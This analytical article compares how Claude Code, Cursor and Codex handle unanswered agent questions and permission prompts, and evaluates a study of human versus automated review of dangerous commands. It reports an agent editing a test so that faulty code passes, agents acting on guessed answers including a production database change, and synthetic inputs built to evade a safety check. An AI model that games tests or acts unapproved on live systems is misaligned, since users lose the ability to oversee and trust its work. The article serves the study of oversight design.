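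A user reported the timer on GitHub on 2 July, and within an hour another user had found a hidden setting that controlled it. The report drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. On 3 July, Anthropic released version 2.1.200, in which questions "no longer auto-continue by default". Users can still turn on a timer, and *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) lists the choices as 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes and never. Claude Code reads this setting only from the user's own configuration, so a shared project cannot turn the timer on for everyone who works on it.

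The fix did not reach all users at once. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) described on 9 July how the agent had answered its own questions three times that day while its user was still thinking. The release with the fix was already six days old, so the user was probably running an earlier version. Neither this post nor nocode.tech's article reports any damage from a wrong guess. Users were angry about losing decisions they had expected to make.

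### Why the developer added a timer

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the change, said in an online discussion of Alders's analysis that he did so because users had told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good, but he apologised for the rollout and agreed that the timer should have been optional and listed in the changelog.

Alders had run into the same problem himself. He had left the agent on jobs he hoped would run for hours, and returned to find it had asked a question early on and done nothing since. Unlike a robotaxi stopped at a junction, a stalled coding job rarely blocks anyone else, but it can waste a night of running time.

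A timer longer than 60 seconds can also keep an agent from sitting idle while the user is away. If the user is gone for eight hours, waiting one minute for an answer uses 0.2% of that time and waiting ten minutes uses 2%. The ten-minute timer is nearly as good for an absent user, and it gives a user who is at the desk ten times as long to think. The delays add up if the agent asks often, since a dozen unanswered questions would mean two hours of waiting.

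One participant in the discussion was looking up the answer in product documentation on a second monitor, and turned back to find that the agent had moved on. The timer had run out just as it would have if the user had gone to bed. People who run several agents at once can also miss a question while answering another. If two agents ask questions at the same moment and the first question takes two minutes to answer, the second expires before the user gets to it.

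Thariq also wrote that he had not really intended the question tool "to be a safety gate", though he realised that some users treated it as one. A commenter replied that nobody should rely on a model's decision to ask, and that the limits on an agent need to come from outside it. This is right about unattended work, because a model that fails to detect a risk will not ask about it. But some users had written instructions that made the agent stop and consult them, and the release disabled those stops without notice. That would have been a problem even if questions were generally a poor safeguard.

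Other users liked the new behaviour. One argued that models are now good enough to pick an option and let people correct it afterwards, which makes it easier to manage many agents. Another wanted the timer for overnight work but thought the agent should always wait for an answer when it asks about deleting something or changing an outside system.

### When silence becomes an answer

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar timer. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user describes brainstorming sessions in which the agent asked up to ten questions at once, some of which took careful thought or research to answer. When time ran out, the agent continued, and the user could not recover the answers already typed.

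A second user put off answering and found that Cursor had told the model that the user chose to skip the questions. Another participant reported that the model would get exactly the same message after a real skip. A deliberate skip can reasonably be taken as leaving the decision to the model, but a user who is simply away has not expressed a preference.

Someone who appears to work for Cursor confirmed both problems in a reply. The user could not extend the timer or turn it off, and the model could not tell a timeout from a skip. This person defended the behavior as the best default for most users and suggested sending late answers as an ordinary message. That helps only if the agent has not already built on the wrong assumption. The thread does not mention a fix.

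Cursor users proposed a separate message telling the model that the question had timed out. Claude Code's July message already did this, so its model had accurate information and could have chosen the most cautious option or listed its guesses for the user to check later. Cursor's model received no such message, so it had no reason to do either.

Accounts of Claude Code's optional timer disagree about what happens when it expires. Tsukuboshi writes that the agent adopts whichever option is highlighted, while nocode.tech reports that the model uses its own judgement. If Tsukuboshi is right, the order of the options matters, because an absent user will always get the highlighted one, just as hurried people in the donation experiments kept whatever was preselected. The session record would also show that option as chosen, although nobody chose it.

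Claude Code's changelog describes a change meant to prevent a closely related problem, in which the agent acts on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Since 8 July, notifications about background tasks have included an explicit statement that no human input has occurred. An accidental answer can also mislead the model. In June, Anthropic let users click on permission prompts and other menus, and some participants in the July discussion complained that they had selected an option by accident when they clicked only to bring the window to the front.

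### Codex and the question that stays open

OpenAI's Codex originally offered its question dialog only in Plan mode, where the user and the agent agree on an approach before work begins. According to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from the software company Aident, the model could attach a time limit to a question. Users saw a 60-second countdown, after which Codex selected an answer itself. A request for a setting to turn this off was still open on 31 July.

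Mercer offers two workarounds. The user can instruct the model never to set a time limit, which works for some people but not reliably. The user can also install a small script that deletes the time limit from each question before Codex displays it. The script is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

OpenAI then began to build a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and keep working. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the model receives an immediate acknowledgement, then gets the answer whenever the user sends it. The older tool, which halts work until the user replies, remains available for decisions on which the whole next step depends.

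In a later test version, the user sees a small counter of open questions. Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* reports that the user can open the questions in any order and move between them without losing a half-written answer. If the user skips a question, the model receives no reply. New questions still show a countdown, but it disappears as soon as the user opens the question or starts typing. This addresses the complaint of the person with the second monitor, provided they open the question before looking anything up. Vaughan does not explain what happens if the countdown runs out.

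With this design, the agent doesn't have to sit idle or guess the answer, as long as it has other work to do. The design relies on the model to work out which tasks depend on the answer. Vaughan recommends instructing the model to continue only with tasks that don't, but the acknowledgement it receives would also allow it to guess and continue with the rest.

The table compares the arrangements. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.0 on 13 November, so Codex may have changed since Vaughan wrote in early September.

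| Agent | Time allowed | If the user does not answer | Can the user remove the timer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 1–3 July | 60 seconds | The model uses its best judgement | Only through a hidden setting |
| Claude Code since 3 July | No limit by default | The agent waits | Yes, it is off unless the user turns it on |
| Cursor | A fixed limit | The model receives a "skip" and continues | No, according to the forum reply |
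| Codex in Plan mode, July | 60 seconds, if the model sets a limit | Codex selects an answer | Only with a workaround |
| Codex test versions, September | The question stays open | Other work continues | The timer clears when the user opens the question |

Anthropic has continued to tighten this feature in Claude Code. Since 9 November, Claude Code has rejected any answer from other software that would set an undocumented timeout field on a question. On 6 November, Anthropic also added a setting that makes the agent immediately refuse any tool call that would otherwise wait for permission, then continue with the rest of its work.

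### Staging or production?

An invented example shows how much an agent's rule for unanswered questions can matter. A developer asks an agent to change how an online shop stores its orders. The agent writes the change and then asks whether to apply it to production, which is the live shop, or to staging, which is a copy for testing. The developer wants staging but has just left for an hour.

Fifty minutes of work remain. Installing the change takes 5 minutes and checking the installed version takes 15. The other 30 minutes are for documentation and extra tests, which do not depend on the user's answer.

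| Rule | While the developer is away | Work finished, counting from the question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The agent does nothing | 110 minutes | An hour of delay |
| Proceed after 60 seconds | The agent picks an answer and finishes the job | 51 minutes | An untested change in the live shop |
| Stop after 60 seconds | The agent ends the task and reports that nobody answered | 110 minutes, plus time to restart | An hour of delay and a restart |
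| Continue only with reversible work | The agent writes the documentation and tests, then waits | 80 minutes | Half an hour of delay |

If the agent proceeds and picks production, customers will use the untested change for 54 minutes before the developer comes back. This kind of mistake does happen. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to alter the structure of a production database.

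Proceeding has a smaller advantage than appears in the table, because the developer cannot use the finished work until minute 60. It saves 50 minutes compared with waiting and 20 minutes compared with continuing only reversible work. If the agent has a 5% chance of wrongly picking production, proceeding beats waiting only if that mistake causes less than about 17 hours of delay (50 minutes divided by 0.05), and beats the reversible-work rule only if it causes less than about 7 hours. Repairing an hour of corrupted orders could easily take longer.

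Stopping and waiting look almost the same here unless the developer stays away until the next day. A waiting agent will resume as soon as somebody answers its question by clicking "staging", even if a colleague has changed the code overnight. An agent that has stopped needs a new instruction, which gives the developer a reason to check whether the old plan still makes sense.

The reversible-work rule can also be less strict than in the table. Installing the change on staging is easy to undo if the test copy holds no real orders and cannot email real customers. The agent could do that first and have everything ready at minute 50. If the developer wanted production, the agent would still need to install and check the change there, but it would already have tested that version. The two possible answers are not equally risky, so an agent that has to guess should choose the reversible one.

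### Deciding what is reversible

Mercer suggests a version of this rule for unattended work. The agent would take the narrowest option when a choice involves only reading, but would stop and wait for explicit approval before making edits, sending external messages, making purchases, changing permissions, deleting anything or expanding the task. This is stricter than the example above because it would also delay the documentation and tests.

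Programmers can use version control to undo an agent's edits to a file, but only if somebody saved the earlier copy. One participant in the July discussion pointed out that Claude Code does not save the user's work before continuing past a question, so a wrong guess could overwrite changes that exist nowhere else. Another had successfully rebuilt lost files from the agent's conversation history, but this is a poor substitute for a saved copy. If an agent saved everything before each guess, far more of its work would be reversible.

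Uploading code is usually harmless, but if the destination is public, anyone may have copied a password from the code before the user notices. Claude Code's automated check now tests whether an upload's destination is public or private, because a command that is routine for a private destination can be irreversible for a public one.

Users also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent working on a test whose correct number only the user knows. The agent picks whichever number makes the test pass, edits the test to match, and delivers faulty code that passes every check. The user could reverse that edit in seconds but has no reason to look for it. An agent that continues without an answer should therefore leave a list of its guesses. For fully automatic runs, Vaughan similarly recommends that the agent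 take the most conservative interpretation and mark each such decision with a comment in the code.

All of these rules require a person or a program to classify each step, and the model that received no answer may classify it wrongly. Limiting what the agent can access is more reliable. One participant in the discussion runs Claude Code in a sandbox with no access to databases or cloud servers. An agent without the password to the live shop cannot install anything there, even if it takes the user's silence as permission.

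### Prompts without a deadline

In August 2026, Anthropic reported how well people review permission prompts. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

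Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. *Auto mode*, in which an automated check reviews tool calls in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected. It follows that 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 were allowed by both.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
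|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. Testers might have done better if auto mode had handled most of the prompts for them, but the study did not test this.

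Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* could only model this decline, but the study measured it in real people. Cutting the number of prompts would not by itself have made testers careful reviewers, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

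The study also does not separate the effect of repetition from other changes over a session. A tester who has seen 50 prompts has also worked longer and gone longer without seeing anything dangerous, which can itself lead people to miss a danger. Anthropic does not explain how it decided when to plant the command, so testers who reached 50 prompts might also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

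It is also unclear whether tired testers became worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or only more willing to approve, because Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands they rejected. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 if they rejected 3% of harmless commands throughout, but stayed at about 0.9 if that rate dropped from 3% to 0.5%. The figure for auto mode is also hard to interpret without the share of harmless commands it blocked, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

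At Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Codex has a similar check. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, it approved 713 of 720 actions that would otherwise have interrupted the user, and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases and asked the user in the other 3, which is few enough for the user to read each request.

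### What the study cannot show about deadlines

Anthropic mentions no time limit on the prompts, so the testers' poor results show that people may not review a command properly even when the software waits for an answer. The testers may still have hurried, because paid testers have their own reasons to finish quickly. The article does not report how long they looked at each prompt.

To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would have to show testers the same prompts with and without one. A 60-second limit would not affect a tester who approves everything within two seconds, but it could greatly affect the few who stop to investigate, and they may be the ones who caught the dangerous commands.

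The agent's default action when a deadline expires could matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose, for illustration, that users leave 20% of prompts unanswered and reject 13.6% of dangerous commands among the rest. If the agent runs unanswered commands, the prompts stop about 11% of dangerous commands. If it blocks unanswered commands, the prompts stop about 31%, but they also stop a fifth of harmless commands.

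The study is even less informative about the July timer, which applied to clarifying questions and never to permission prompts. Users seem to treat some kinds of request very differently from others. In ordinary use of Claude Code, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Plans are easier to judge than single commands because they explain what the agent intends to do, and they arrive less often. But users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate does not show that they are good at finding dangerous plans. Most permission requests are harmless, so a low rejection rate for them is partly correct.

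Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. It has a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets its models work for longer without interruption. The planted commands were also the kind that the check is meant to block. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of that gap.

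Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found weaknesses when it tested the check with synthetic examples designed to defeat it. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Human review's 13.6% is still a poor score, but these results mean that 89% is not a safe estimate of how auto mode would perform against every threat.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August. If auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer who follows that advice would do better to review the change as a separate task before the agent starts than in a prompt that comes after dozens of others.
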